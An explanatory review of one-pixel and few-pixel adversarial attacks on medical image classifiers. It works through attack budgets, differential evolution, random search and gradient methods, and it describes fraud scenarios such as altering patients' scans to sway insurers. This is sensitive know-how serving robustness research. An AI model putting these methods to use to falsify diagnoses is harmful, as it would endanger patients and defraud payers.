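# One-pixel and multi-pixel attacks on medical image classifiers, and the missing standard for an attack budget

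## Diagnostic classifiers, adversarial examples and attack budgets

One-pixel and multi-pixel attacks make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing only one pixel of its input, or a few dozen. Computer scientists first demonstrated them on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They matter to medicine because computer-aided diagnosis (CAD), software that marks or classifies findings in medical images to support a clinician, runs on closely related neural networks. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that nearly all of the most successful published methods in medical computer vision started from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved the first computer vision program for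 making a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

To test how easily a diagnostic classifier fails, a researcher must first decide what the attacker may change. These permitted changes are called the attack budget, and there is no agreed standard for it in medical imaging. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and found that even the measures of success differ between studies.

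### From pixels to a diagnosis

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a greyscale image of h × w pixels as a vector x with one entry per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1; a colour image has three entries per pixel. The network is a function F that turns x into m numbers, one for each class. Each lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. These are the confidence scores, and the label is the class with the highest one:

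C(x) = arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

Many diagnostic tasks have only two classes, such as "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) and "no finding" on a chest X-ray. The software then needs only one score for disease, s(x), and reports disease whenever s(x) is at or above a threshold τ. Choosing the class with the higher score is equivalent to setting τ at 0.5. A developer who fears missed cancers more than false alarms can set τ lower.

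The threshold τ affects how hard an attack is, because the attacker only needs to push the score across it, not make the network confident in a wrong answer. With τ at 0.5, the score of an image at 0.52 has to change much less than that of an image at 0.99. Lowering τ to 0.3 makes it harder to push the first image below the threshold, although neither the network nor the image has changed. The classes can also contain a cut-off. One of the classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues trained detects "referable" diabetic retinopathy, meaning damage to the retina of grade 2 or worse, so a healthy eye and an eye with grade 1 damage share a label.

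### Adversarial examples and access to the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Definitions differ on how close it must stay to a genuine input. Carlini and Wagner require the altered image x′ to be near an original x under some measure of distance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not an original exists. Sparse attacks, which limit how many pixels change, fit the narrower definition because they edit a real image.

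In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, so that C(x′) = t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same. Attacks can still be distinguished by the direction of the error, as disease-to-normal (a missed finding) or normal-to-disease (a false finding).

Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim model. A white-box attacker has its parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can only query the model, which means submitting an image and seeing the output. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a realistic test may also cap the number of queries. Carlini and Wagner assume full access because a black-box attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images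 against the real target. Finlayson and colleagues used this transfer method without querying the victim at all, and also called it a black-box attack. The term therefore covers different situations, and a reader comparing success rates has to check which one applies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute NIST tries to establish a common terminology.

### Three norms and one optimisation problem

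Write δ = x′ − x for the change to the image. Researchers usually measure its size in one of three ways:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of pixels i at which δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

In a colour image, a literal count of changed array entries can count a single pixel up to three times. Carlini and Wagner instead count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling the size of a change leaves the count the same. Sparse attacks are unusual for this reason: an L0 budget lets k pixels take any value, whereas an L∞ budget lets every pixel change, but only slightly.

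For an image x with correct label y, an untargeted sparse attack is then the following problem:

minimise F(x + δ)ᵧ over δ

subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The attacker looks for the change δ that most lowers the score of the correct class, and succeeds as soon as C(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises F(x + δ)ₜ, the score of the target class t. Setting k = 1 gives the one-pixel attack.

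The attacker has to choose both which pixels to alter and what values to give them. The choice of pixels is discrete, so the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient from one position to another. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of pixels altered. A 32 × 32 colour image with 256 levels per channel has about 17 billion one-pixel variants and around 10²⁰ two-pixel variants.

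### The first one-pixel results

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), at Kyushu University in Japan, made the first systematic measurements of one-pixel attacks in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. They knew of one earlier paper that had changed labels with a single pixel, by Narodytska and colleagues, who used the one-pixel attack as the starting point for an attack on about 30 pixels out of 1,024. Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate pixels over many rounds, and they needed only the attacked model's confidence scores.

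Their main test used three convolutional networks and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each of 500 images per network, they ran nine targeted attacks, one towards each of the other classes, and counted the image as vulnerable if any of the nine worked. Changing one pixel was enough to fool AllConv on 68.71% of images, Network in Network on 72.85% and VGG16 on 63.53%. The average of the three, 68.36%, is the figure in the paper's abstract.

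That figure comes from a version of the test set hosted by Kaggle, a data-science competition site, which contains blurred, rotated and clipped pictures and some with random bad pixels already in them. Su and colleagues also kept images that the networks had misclassified before any attack. When they used only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, with slightly modified networks, the rates fell to 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. Roughly three in ten is the better figure for a medical setting, because an attacker gains little from changing a diagnosis that was already wrong.

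The ImageNet experiment tested a single network, AlexNet, on 150 images of 227 × 227 pixels. Changing one pixel changed the label of 16.04% of them, or about 24 images. AlexNet was a weak classifier, with an accuracy of 57.26% on unaltered images, and when the attack succeeded, the wrong class had an average score of only 22.91%.

Other results from the same paper help interpret a sparse budget. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the attack changed the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps per colour channel, on a scale of 0 to 255. Allowing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%. Random search, with no evolution, still succeeded on 49.70% of images for AllConv and 41.72% for Network in Network, but only 15.57% for VGG16, so vulnerable pixels were common enough to find by chance on two of the networks. Images were also more easily misclassified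 as similar classes, with cats mistaken for dogs far more readily than for automobiles. This is a little worrying for diagnosis, where the classes that matter most can look very much alike.

### Motives for attacking a diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues give mainly financial reasons why someone might want to fool a medical classifier. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite puts medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", choosing the billing codes that pay the most, and insurers respond by demanding particular tests as proof. If insurers came to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying, anyone able to manipulate its output could influence their payment decisions.

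Their examples include both false positives and false negatives. A Florida dermatologist received 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer tried to prevent such cases by having a classifier check every skin image, a dishonest doctor could alter harmless images until the classifier confirmed that surgery was necessary. An insurer that wanted fewer eye operations could alter mildly positive retinal images until the classifier labelled them normal. A company running a drug trial could similarly alter the chest scans used to measure whether tumours have shrunk.

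Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker has reason to alter a patient's image subtly rather than submit a picture of somebody else's tumour. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a substituted image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. A subtly altered image would pass that check. Finlayson and colleagues add that specialists often disagree about the true diagnosis, and that an attacker who alters only borderline cases would be very hard to catch.

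They also ran non-sparse attacks on three classifiers of their own, for retinal images, chest X-rays and skin lesions. The main method adjusted the whole image under an L∞ limit of 0.02. With white-box access, it cut accuracy from between 87.6% and 94.9% to zero on all three tasks. Adversarial images made with a separately trained network cut accuracy to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin lesions. The experiment shows that medical classifiers share the general weakness to adversarial examples, but it does not show how they respond to one-pixel changes.

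Finlayson conceded that the case for a real threat was weaker than the case for a motive. In 2019 he and his co-authors published a policy paper in *Science*, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, which dealt much less with images and more with insurance claims. His companion piece, *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), said he did not think attacks on imaging systems were "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator using computer vision for approvals. He also thought many doctors would balk at faking an image outright but feel comfortable rotating one, or sending the most favourable of several. On murder by misdiagnosis, he told Axios, in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". Access may be less of an obstacle than motive, since *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image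 Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that imaging systems have the most security problems of all connected medical devices.

### One-pixel attacks as a medical threat model

Sipola and Kokkonen (2021), at JAMK University of Applied Sciences in Finland, brought the two lines of work together in *One-Pixel Attacks Against Medical Imaging*. They describe an attack on a classifier that labels an image as normal or as showing signs of disease and returns a score between 0 and 1. The attacker intercepts the image before it reaches the model, makes many copies with one pixel changed in each, and submits them all. The attacker then uses the scores to select the copies that come closest to fooling the model and builds the next batch from them. The search ends when the model assigns a copy to the other class with acceptable certainty, or when new batches stop bringing improvement.

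Sipola and Kokkonen have in mind an attacker who wants to create distrust more than to commit fraud. They cite the blackmail of a Finnish psychotherapy service and 40,000 of its customers, and suggest that manipulated diagnoses could damage confidence in healthcare in the same way. A false finding would waste medical resources, and a hidden one could delay treatment, perhaps fatally. They present a framework without an experiment and leave to later research whether the attack works on real medical data.

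### What the budget stands for

Researchers who test classifiers on photographs do not normally check whether the original label is still correct for the altered image. The standard evaluation that Gilmer and colleagues describe reuses the original label and counts any other answer as an error. This assumes that a person would still see the same thing after any change within the attack budget. The assumption is easy to believe for a one-pixel attack, because changing one pixel does not make a picture of a dog look like a cat.

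Even on photographs, the norms only roughly match human vision. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance measure matches it perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues were more critical, pointing out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under any of the usual norms. They also separated two requirements that a small budget tends to conflate. A change can be *indistinguishable*, meaning that a person cannot detect it at all, or only *content-preserving*, meaning that it may be plain to see but the picture still shows what it showed before. A bright dot on a photograph of a dog is detectable but preserves the content, which is the requirement that matters for most purposes.

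For medical images, the second requirement is the one in doubt. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, note that the regions that decide a diagnosis usually occupy only a few pixels. They are warning about filters that might erase such regions, but an attacker could erase them too. If a speck of calcium covers four pixels of a mammogram, an L0 budget of four allows an attacker to overwrite it with the grey of the surrounding tissue. The same budget allows four pixels to be changed in the black margin outside the breast. If the diagnosis changes after the edit to the margin, the classifier has made an error. But if the speck has been overwritten, the image no longer shows the finding, and "normal" may be the right reading. A success rate that combines the two kinds of edit may therefore count correct readings of an altered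 image as model failures.

Diagnostic images also have a different observer, a radiologist whose job is to look for small irregularities. Gilmer and colleagues remark that whether a person notices an alteration depends on how long they look and how much they want to find it. Where radiologists disagree about the original image, there is no agreed reading for the budget to preserve. Yet the survey by Dong and colleagues keeps the convention from photographs, with a limit meant to guarantee imperceptibility and L∞ as the main measure. A budget for diagnostic images would instead need to specify how many pixels an attacker may change, where and by how much, before a radiologist would have good reason to read the image differently.

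## How an attack finds the pixels to change

Diagnostic networks often receive images of 224 × 224 pixels, far larger than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so an attacker has many more changes to choose from. A colour image of this size has 224 × 224 × 256³ = 841,813,590,016 one-pixel variants. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) gives this figure as the reason for not trying them all. A greyscale image has 224 × 224 × 256 variants, about 12.8 million. At 1,000 queries a second, testing every greyscale variant would take about three and a half hours, and testing every colour variant would take almost 27 years. Allowing a second pixel raises the greyscale total to around 82 trillion, too many to test. Researchers therefore test a small sample of the possible changes and use the victim model's scores to choose which ones to test next.

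### Differential evolution step by step

Differential evolution operates on lists of numbers, so the attacker writes each candidate change as a list. For a colour image, a one-pixel change is (x, y, r, g, b), where x and y give the pixel's position and r, g and b its new colour. For a greyscale image, it is (x, y, i), where i is the new grey level. To test a candidate, the attacker applies it to a fresh copy of the image and queries the victim model.

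The search starts from a random population of candidates. The 2023 medical study used 100, and Su and colleagues used 400. Su and colleagues chose pixel positions uniformly at random and drew colour values from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. Nearly a third of those draws fall outside the range from 0 to 255, so many candidates begin with extreme colours.

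Each round then produces new candidates by mutation. The program picks three existing candidates a, b and c at random and computes

v = a + F(b − c)

where F is a scaling factor, set to 0.5 in both studies. Take three greyscale candidates, a = (100, 80, 200), b = (120, 60, 250) and c = (90, 100, 50). The difference b − c is (30, −40, 200), and half of it is (15, −20, 100). Adding this to a gives (115, 60, 300). Grey levels stop at 255, so the program clips the last number, and the new candidate is a white pixel at position (115, 60). The formula printed in the paper by Su and colleagues has a plus sign between the last two candidates, which is almost certainly a misprint. It would give (205, 160, 350) here, and the candidates would keep drifting towards one corner of the image.

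The difference between two candidates also sets the step size. Early in the search the candidates are scattered, so the differences are large and new candidates land far from existing ones. Once the survivors gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search concentrates on the areas around those pixels. This helps only if pixels near a vulnerable one tend to be vulnerable too.

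Many versions of differential evolution include a crossover step, which mixes the numbers of a new candidate with those of an old one. Su and colleagues and the medical study both left it out. In the selection step, both compared each new candidate only with its parent, the old candidate at the same place in the list, and kept whichever did more to lower the correct class's score or raise the target's. In the medical study, a tie goes to the parent. Comparing candidates in pairs keeps the population varied, because a cluster of similar candidates around one good pixel cannot replace all the others at once.

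The search ends when it succeeds or reaches 100 rounds, the limit in both studies, but the rules for success vary. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* first describes stopping as soon as one image changes class, but its experimental settings require more than 1% of a generation to succeed, or at least two candidates out of 100. Su and colleagues stopped early when the target class passed 50% on CIFAR-10, or when the correct class fell below 5% on ImageNet.

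With a population of 100, a full run takes 100 queries for the initial candidates and 100 more in each of 100 generations, or 10,100 in total. This assumes that the program stores the parents' scores. Resubmitting the parents with the children in every generation, as described in the medical study, would roughly double the number. The 10,100 queries cover only about one in 83 million of the colour variants, or one in 1,270 of the greyscale ones. Su and colleagues used a larger population and needed an average of 12,400 evaluations per image for Network in Network and 25,600 for AlexNet. Limiting the number of queries per image could therefore stop many of these attacks early.

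### More pixels and several diagnoses

To change two greyscale pixels, the attacker extends the list to (x₁, y₁, i₁, x₂, y₂, i₂), adding three more numbers for each further pixel. Each colour pixel takes five numbers. Mutation and selection work as before. The number of pixels in the list is an upper limit on how many change, because two entries can land on the same position. A longer list gives the attacker more ways to succeed, but a population of the same size covers a much smaller share of the possible lists.

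A chest X-ray can show several diseases, but Su and colleagues assumed that each image belongs to exactly one class. A multi-label classifier gives every disease its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to 1. It reports each disease whose score exceeds a threshold and treats the image as normal if none does. An attacker who lowers only one score may leave the other findings unchanged.

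The medical study replaced the single score with the cosine similarity between the label vector l, which marks each disease as present or absent, and the vector of scores c:

sim(l, c) = (l · c) / max(‖l‖ ‖c‖, 10⁻⁵)

An untargeted attack minimises the similarity to the correct labels, and a targeted one maximises the similarity to the labels the attacker wants. The small constant prevents division by zero. The attack first rescales labels and scores from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. Without this step, a normal image would have a label vector of zeros, its similarity to any scores would be zero, and the search could not rank candidate changes.

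Suppose an image shows the first of three diseases, so that its rescaled label is (1, −1, −1). Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 become (0.8, −0.6, −0.8), and the similarity is 0.99. If an altered pixel lowers the first score to 0.4, the similarity falls to 0.68 and, with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier no longer reports the disease. But the similarity can fall even further while all three labels stay correct, as it does with scores of 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49, which give 0.60. Pairwise selection would keep this candidate over the one that hid the disease. Cosine similarity guides the search when there are several labels, but it is an imperfect substitute for counting wrong diagnoses.

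### Starting with noise and discarding pixels

In *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024) considered a one-pixel attack impractical on 224 × 224 images and pointed out that Su and colleagues had worked mostly with 32 × 32 images. The paper's method, decrease group differential evolution, begins by changing the whole image and then looks for changes it can undo.

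The program first adds random noise to every pixel, trying again until the classifier mislabels the image. It then keeps a random subset of the altered pixels, restores the others and queries the classifier. If the label is still wrong, this smaller subset becomes the new starting point. The program generates candidates by mutation and crossover and selects greedily between rounds, but each accepted solution changes only pixels that the previous one changed. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, most of the reduction in altered pixels came in the first 400 iterations, and the final images had 7 to 55 altered pixels.

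Because the label stays wrong throughout, the attacker has a working adversarial image at every stage. However, once the program restores a pixel to its original value, it cannot alter that pixel again. Suppose that pixel A alone would fool the classifier, and that pixels B and C would do so only together. If the program restores A while B and C remain altered, it will finish with two pixels and miss the one-pixel solution. The final count is therefore an upper bound on the number of pixels needed, and another run with different noise could produce a lower one.

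The method also depends on the initial noise. Random noise failed to change the label of 36% of the skin images, so pruning could not begin on those. When the noise did change the label, the starting image could be so degraded that "no disease" was a reasonable answer. Pruning removes most of that damage, but the final image still has to be checked for changed pixels that cover the finding.

### Hiding the changed pixel

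An attacker who cares only about the score often ends up with a conspicuous pixel. In an earlier attack on a breast cancer detector, a group at JAMK had produced bright yellow dots on tissue images, which a person could easily see. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen (2021), in *Color-optimized one-pixel attack against digital pathology images*, therefore added colour to the objective. For the disease-to-normal direction, the search minimises

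f = 0.6 g + 0.4 h

where g is the classifier's score for mitosis (cell division, which can indicate cancer) and h is the colour error. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the new pixel's red, green and blue values and the average colour of its eight neighbours. The attack does not compare the new colour with the pixel's own old colour, so a pixel that already stood out could end up blending in better than before.

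The weights set the trade-off between a pixel's visibility and its effect on the classifier's score. A colour error of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly 77 of 256 levels, adds 0.12 to the objective, so a more visible pixel improves the objective only if it lowers the score by more than 0.2. For the normal-to-disease direction, Korpihalkola and colleagues replaced g with 1 − g and used weights of 0.7 and 0.3, because the score had proved difficult to raise.

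They also changed the search. They chose each pixel's initial colour from within 50 levels of its neighbours' average, and excluded the outermost rows and columns so that every pixel had eight neighbours. Mutation started from the best candidate found so far instead of a random one, and they used crossover again. The population was much larger, at 1,500, but the search ran for at most 20 rounds, which allows about 31,500 queries.

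Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked a publicly available IBM detector that scores 64 × 64-pixel tiles for signs of mitosis. They altered 1,771 tiles with mitosis, all of which had originally scored at least 0.90. The median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94, but a minority of tiles were very sensitive. After the attack, the 10th percentile was 0.12 and the 20th percentile was 0.67, so between 10% and 20% of the tiles fell below 0.5. They also tried to raise the scores of 2,849 normal tiles but flipped none, and the highest score they reached was 0.43.

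Korpihalkola and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not always succeed as well as one that optimises the score alone. When the attack changed a classification from disease to normal, the successful pixels were mostly brown. Attempts to change normal to disease typically used black pixels next to other dark areas. The researchers chose the first pair of weights by looking at the results. Their claim that a person would struggle to see the change rests on this judgement and on example images, and they did not test it on pathologists. The colour term also makes the attack budget harder to state, because it discourages visible changes without ruling them out. Two images attacked with the same formula can therefore contain pixels of very different contrast.

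### Gradients and random search

A white-box attacker can use the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change. Papernot and colleagues introduced an early method for this, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ that shows how a small change to each pixel i would affect the score of each class j. It uses this table to build a saliency map, which gives the highest rank to pixels that would raise the target class's score and lower the others. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a loop in which the attacker changes the selected pixels and removes them from the search before the next round. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that JSMA succeeded 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input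 values, though it ran slowly. In a 224 × 224 image, the same percentage would be about 2,000 pixels.

A gradient describes how the classifier's score responds to a small change in a pixel, but a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white. Over that range, the score can rise and then fall, or stay flat until the pixel is very bright, so the gradient at the original value may be misleading.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients. It keeps a single candidate image with exactly k changed pixels. The pixels start at random positions, and each gets a colour whose red, green and blue values are each at either the minimum or the maximum. Only eight such colours exist, which makes the search much smaller but rules out subtle changes. In each round, the attack swaps some of the k pixels for new ones with random colours.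 It keeps the swap if the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The number of pixels swapped per round falls over time.

Croce and colleagues compared several attacks on two networks trained on ImageNet, using 224 × 224 pixel images and a budget of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. The error rates below were measured after the attack and include images that the network had already misclassified before it.

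| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA variant | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA variant with estimated gradients | Black-box | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD₀ | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

PGD₀ moves all the pixels along the gradient, then keeps only the k largest changes. It did much better than the JSMA variant but worse than Sparse-RS, which had less information. JSMA improved slightly when it used estimated gradients, so more accurate gradients did not guarantee better pixel choices. CornerSearch used up to 600,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for the other black-box attacks, so Croce and colleagues tested it on only 100 images instead of 500. Raising the budget to 150 pixels made Sparse-RS much faster, and it fooled VGG-16 on every correctly classified image with a median of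 25 queries.

White-box methods have since become stronger. *SegPAR* (2026) explains that PGD₀ tends to get stuck in local optima and that a later method, Sparse-PGD, reduces the problem by separating the size of the changes from their location. Sparse-PGD stores a possible change for every pixel and a separate mask that selects k of them. One version of its gradient ignores the mask, so the attack can also improve the changes stored for unselected pixels, which may be selected later. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget. The paper's own method uses gradients to suggest pixels and the measured loss to decide whether to keep them.

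Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, set no limit on the number of changes in advance and looked for the smallest number that would work. Counting is unsuitable for gradient methods, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes. They replaced it with a smooth approximation:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack minimises this sum together with a loss that is zero once the network mislabels the image. Minimisation alone would alter every value a little, so after each step the program resets changes below a cut-off to zero. It raises the cut-off while the network mislabels the image and lowers it otherwise.

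On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, σ-zero needed to change a median of only five values. At fixed budgets, it beat Sparse-RS, PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 configurations. Cinà and colleagues counted each colour channel separately, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the later paper's verdict on Sparse-PGD. Under their count, five changed values can mean two to five changed pixels. Croce and colleagues warn that pixel budgets and channel budgets are not directly comparable, and attacks may rank differently under each. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses one smooth formula that can count individual values, pixels or groups.

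The tests of Sparse-RS and σ-zero used photographs and handwritten digits, so they do not show which attack is best on medical images, but they do make it risky to judge a diagnostic network by differential evolution alone. Morshed and colleagues found that differential evolution was the most common search in the one-pixel literature, but took this to mean that it was widely used, not that it was superior. The studies they reviewed also tried particle swarms, program synthesis and other optimisers, and one variant, RISOPA, was up to 57 times faster.

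### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Anyone can verify a successful attack by submitting the altered image to the classifier. A failed search shows only that none of the pixel changes tested worked. The success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of vulnerable images, and a better search can raise it even if the model stays the same.

In an extreme example from Cinà and colleagues, an older attack by Brendel and Bethge found adversarial images in 14.70% of cases on one CIFAR-10 network, even with no limit on the number of changed values, while σ-zero found them in 100%. The older attack often stopped because it could not find a starting point. On VGG16, random search failed on most of the images where differential evolution succeeded, although Su and colleagues report the same number of evaluations for both. They also saw scores drop abruptly from one generation to the next,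 so a search that stopped one generation earlier could have recorded a failure. For ImageNet they kept the CIFAR-10 settings although the images had 50 times as many pixels, and they expected more generations or a larger population to raise their success rates.

An attack's search can work better under a tighter budget. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the sum of all changes to an image, then added a cap on each individual value. On a vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and 67.25% with it. Every change allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the cap cannot have made the model more vulnerable; the search did better in the smaller space. They also found that applying the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished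 image. A tester who finds a bright pixel and then dims it to fit a clinical limit could therefore badly underestimate the attack.

The same caution applies to the 2,849 normal tissue tiles whose classification Korpihalkola and colleagues failed to change. Each tile had almost 69 billion one-pixel variants, and the search could examine about 31,500 of them. The search also started from colours close to the surrounding tissue and penalised strong contrast, although the classifier may respond to strong contrast. The result is evidence that this attack rarely works on normal tiles, but a pixel that stands out more might still succeed.

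If an attack can change only one pixel of a greyscale image, a tester can try every possible change, which means 12.8 million variants for a 224 × 224 image. If none of them changes the label, the tester has proved that no one-pixel attack exists for that image and model. Morshed and colleagues list two studies that used exhaustive search. Larger budgets have no general shortcut. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the images grow.

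## Why a single pixel can change a network's output

The margin is the distance an attack has to move a classifier's score to reach the threshold. If a chest X-ray scores 0.9 for disease and the threshold is 0.5, the margin is 0.4. Whether changing one pixel can move the score that far depends on how strongly the score responds to that pixel and how much the pixel's value can change.

### Margins and gradients

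For small changes, each pixel's effect on the score s is roughly its gradient ∂s/∂xᵢ times the change in its value, and the effects add up:

s(x + δ) − s(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

A first-order, or linear, account of an attack assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as a pixel brightens. Suppose the disease score is 0.9 and falls by 0.5 when one pixel goes from black to white. Turning that pixel white lowers the score to 0.4, and the classifier no longer reports disease. If the pixel had started at mid-grey, its value could have changed only half as far, so the score would have fallen only to 0.65 and the classifier would still report disease.

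A dense perturbation changes every pixel slightly and relies on the sum of many tiny effects. A 224 × 224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels. If the mean absolute gradient is 0.002 and the attacker moves each pixel by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is

50,176 × 0.002 × 2/255 ≈ 0.79

An average pixel contributes only about 0.000016, yet the score drops to 0.11. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a common dense attack, makes this change in a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ), where ℓ is the loss, which measures the network's error on the correct label, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) cites an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that this near-linear behaviour is one of the main reasons networks can be fooled.

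A dense attack therefore depends on the sum of the absolute gradients, while a one-pixel attack needs at least one pixel with a very large effect. The vulnerable pixel in the example has a gradient 250 times the average. If every pixel had a gradient of 0.002, the dense attack would work just as well, but no single pixel could move the score by more than 0.002. Vargas and Su also warn that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and that a network vulnerable to a one-pixel attack may withstand the usual ones.

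The linear account becomes unreliable when one pixel changes a lot. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit that computes max(0, xᵢ − 0.6) has a gradient of zero when the pixel is at 0.2, so the linear account predicts no effect. But turning the pixel white (xᵢ = 1) raises the unit's output to 0.4.

The final step, which converts the network's raw output z to a score, is also curved. With two classes, the score is often s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is s(1 − s), or 0.09 at a score of 0.9. The black pixel above has a gradient of 0.5 in the score, so its gradient in z must be about 5.6. If z responds linearly, turning the pixel white lowers z from 2.2 to −3.4 and the score from 0.9 to 0.03, far below the predicted 0.4.

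### From one pixel to the last layer

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each output is a weighted sum of nine neighbouring inputs, so one altered pixel can change nine outputs. A second 3 × 3 layer can spread the change to a 5 × 5 area, and L layers can spread it to an area 2L + 1 positions wide. Sixteen layers can carry a change at the centre of a 32 × 32 image to every other position. The part of the image that can influence an output is called that output's receptive field.

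Pooling layers shrink the grid, usually by replacing each 2 × 2 block with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the block. If the altered value is the largest, it passes through unchanged, but if the alteration leaves the largest value the same, it has no effect on that block's output. Average pooling always passes the change on, divided by four. After either kind of pooling, the next kernel covers a wider part of the original image.

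To follow a changed pixel through a real network, Vargas and Su drew propagation maps. They ran the original and the altered image through the same network and subtracted the outputs of each layer:

PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ)

FMᵢ,ₖ is the feature map, or grid of outputs, that kernel k produces in layer i for the original image, and FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ is the feature map for the altered image. At each position, the difference map records the largest difference between the two over all kernels. A second version records the average. The printed formula has no absolute-value signs, although the abstract refers to absolute differences.

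Vargas and Su applied the method to a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew through the layers until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. In places, it was nearly as large as the original image's highest value in that layer.

But some failed attacks looked similar. In one, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and lowered the network's confidence in the correct class from 99% to 52%, not quite enough to change the label. A third pixel's effect also spread widely but lowered the confidence by only one percentage point. The average size of the difference did not distinguish the 318 successful attacks from the 682 failed ones, though the successful pixels tended to lie nearer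 the centre of the image. A change that reaches the last layer alters the label only if it pushes the output far enough towards another class. Propagation maps show the size of the change but not whether it pushes the output that way.

Vargas and Su then tested whether vulnerable pixels have vulnerable neighbours. They attacked 5,000 images and recorded every successful one-pixel change, 1,638 for ResNet and 2,934 for LeNet, a much smaller network. They applied the same colour change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, without a new search, and separately to a random pixel. Changing the adjacent pixel worked for 31.3% of the successful attacks on ResNet and 33.1% of those on LeNet, compared with 3.1% and 4.9% for the random pixel.

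Vargas and Su concluded that the weakness lies in receptive fields, not in individual pixels or neurons. Neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units, which fits the result, but a kernel gives each position its own weight, and the attack failed on about two-thirds of the neighbouring pixels. The result helps explain why differential evolution works. They also suggested that an altered pixel draws the network's attention away from the object, much as a magician distracts an audience, but they did not test this hypothesis.

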